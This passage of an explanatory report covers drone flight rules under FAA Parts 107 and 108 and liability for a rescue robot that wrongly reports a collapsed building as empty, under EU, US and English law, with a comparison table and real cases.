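The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Part 107 rules require a pilot or a network of observers to keep most commercial drones in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* calls this a significant limitation in disasters, when the area to be inspected may stretch for dozens of miles. The rule helps explain why some police drone programmes post a licensed pilot on a roof while someone else flies the drone from headquarters.

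Public agencies can also ask the FAA for authority to fly drones as public aircraft, and the FAA can approve urgent requests quickly during an emergency. When someone's life is at risk, first responders can get a "tactical" waiver to fly a drone out of the pilot's sight, but it must stay within 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) of the pilot. The FAA does not regulate flights inside buildings, so a drone searching a burnt-out apartment needs no waiver once it is indoors.

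The proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight without individual waivers. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the flights, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene when necessary. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* lists public safety among the uses. Drones would have to stay below 400 feet and take off from designated sites with controlled access. The launch-site rule suits a police drone on a station roof much better than one that a crew carries to a rubble pile, so rescue teams may still need waivers.

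The FAA has missed two deadlines for its Part 108 rule. President Trump ordered the agency to finish it by 1 February 2026 (DroneXL, 2026), and Congress set a separate deadline of 7 December. On the morning of 8 December, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The main dispute is over when drones and crewed aircraft must give way to each other. An earlier article, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), explains that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. Aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports would be exempt. A rescue helicopter landing in a field might not be exempt, so its crew would need to know that its transmitter was working. The pilots' association AOPA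 wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that broadcast nothing.

These rules are about collisions. A drone could comply with every one of them and still overlook a person on the ground.

### Claims against a manufacturer in Europe

The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Families harmed by robots that reached the market earlier must rely on rules from 1985. If a country misses the deadline, a family there cannot sue a private manufacturer directly under the directive.

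Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. The cleaner's family could therefore sue the company that developed the detection software as well as the robot's manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside a business.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after the sale. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. This could matter greatly for rescue robots, but a single missed person would not prove that a robot was defective, because no detector finds everyone.

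The family would need evidence that the manufacturer holds. The directive deals with this in steps:

1. The family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, such as a log that places the robot in the storeroom where the cleaner lay.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
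4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, was likely. The court then presumes the missing element, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it.

Step two would probably be decisive in the office building case, because it could reveal the 50% detection figure that the manufacturer left out of the manual. A court could reasonably find that a robot sold for collapsed buildings was defective without that warning. The fire service's own carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the family.

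The manufacturer could still argue that the family's complaint was about wrong information. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The robot's report is easier to treat as a product failure, because the robot's own detector produced it and detecting people was the robot's job. Until a court decides such a case, though, manufacturers can still try the argument.

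The directive gives the family no claim against the fire service as the robot's user. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI, including some against users. Claims against a fire service therefore depend on each country's own law.

### Immunity and rescuer protection in the United States

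US product liability comes mostly from state law. In most states, a family can sue over a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning. The undisclosed 50% figure would support a strong missing-warning claim. Courts have disagreed about whether software by itself is a product, but this matters less when the software comes inside a robot. The family can also demand documents from the manufacturer before trial, so it needs special disclosure rules less than a European family does.

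Suing the fire service is much harder. Federal law lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy discretion. States have their own rules. In California, public bodies and their employees are not liable for injuries caused by the condition of firefighting equipment or by fighting fires, except in some vehicle accidents. Another California law protects them when they use their discretion in a declared emergency.

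Many states also hold that a fire service owes its duty to the public as a whole and not to any particular person. New York makes an exception if the service promised to help someone, knew that failing to act could cause harm, had direct contact with them and led them to rely on the promise. The cleaner never spoke to anyone, so his family would probably lose. If he had phoned for help and stopped trying to crawl out because a dispatcher told him to wait, the family would have a much better case.

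Good Samaritan laws protect people who voluntarily give emergency help in good faith. They usually do not cover gross negligence, and many do not cover people whose job is to respond. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects individual volunteers for non-profit and public bodies, but not the organisations themselves. It also excludes harm from operating an aircraft or vehicle for which a state requires a licence or insurance, so a volunteer drone pilot's protection may depend on state rules. None of these laws was written for companies that sell robots, and a manufacturer would be unlikely to qualify as a volunteer.

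English law focuses on whether the rescuers made things worse. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that a fire brigade does not owe a property owner a duty of care merely by turning up and fighting a fire. It still held the brigade liable because an officer had ordered the sprinklers off and the fire had spread. The cleaner's family could argue that the robot's report also made his position worse, because a crew that would have found him was sent away as a result. The brigade could reply that it had only failed to rescue him. The outcome would depend largely on whether the crew had been about to search.

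### Who would pay for a wrong "empty" report?

The table shows how these rules apply to variations on the office case. Unless stated otherwise, the robot went on sale after 9 December 2026.

| Situation | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer concealed the 50% figure | Strong claim against the manufacturer | Strong claim against the manufacturer |
| The manufacturer disclosed it, but the fire service ignored it | Weak product claim; any claim against the service depends on national law | Weak product claim; the service is probably immune |
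| A university lent its own research prototype | The directive may not apply, so the family may have to prove negligence | The family may have to prove negligence, and a public university may be immune |
| The robot went on sale in 2025 | The 1985 rules apply, without the new help with evidence | The date makes no difference |
| The cleaner would have died anyway | The claim probably fails | The claim probably fails |

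The Californian family whose fire service ignored a clear warning is the most likely to have no one to sue. The manufacturer did what it should have done, and the fire service is protected from liability. A compensation fund that did not require proof of fault would make the most difference in that situation.

The EU directive covers products that someone supplies or first uses in the course of a business, so it may not cover a prototype that researchers bring to a disaster themselves, as the German team did in Essen. A fire service that accepts such help should agree in advance who will compensate anyone the robot harms.

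### Cases and investigations

In August 2021, a police drone hovering at about 400 feet near Toronto struck a small plane that was coming in to land at Buttonville airport. Nobody was hurt, but the plane was badly damaged. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the drone's pilot had probably been too busy to watch it properly or follow the radio. The board investigates accidents to prevent others, and does not assign blame or liability.

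In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman by detonating explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot, and in 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. People had steered the robot and chosen to detonate the explosives, so the case did not test who is responsible for a decision made by an autonomous robot.

A California court ruling could help families seeking evidence after a robot fails. Arturo Castañares, a newspaper publisher, asked the city of Chula Vista for a month of video from the drones its police send to emergency calls. The city refused, treating all the footage as investigative records. In December 2023, a state appeals court ruled that the city could not withhold every video on that ground, because some flights had nothing to do with a suspected crime. A family could use the same argument to ask for a search robot's footage, but would have a harder time if the police were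 also investigating what caused the disaster.
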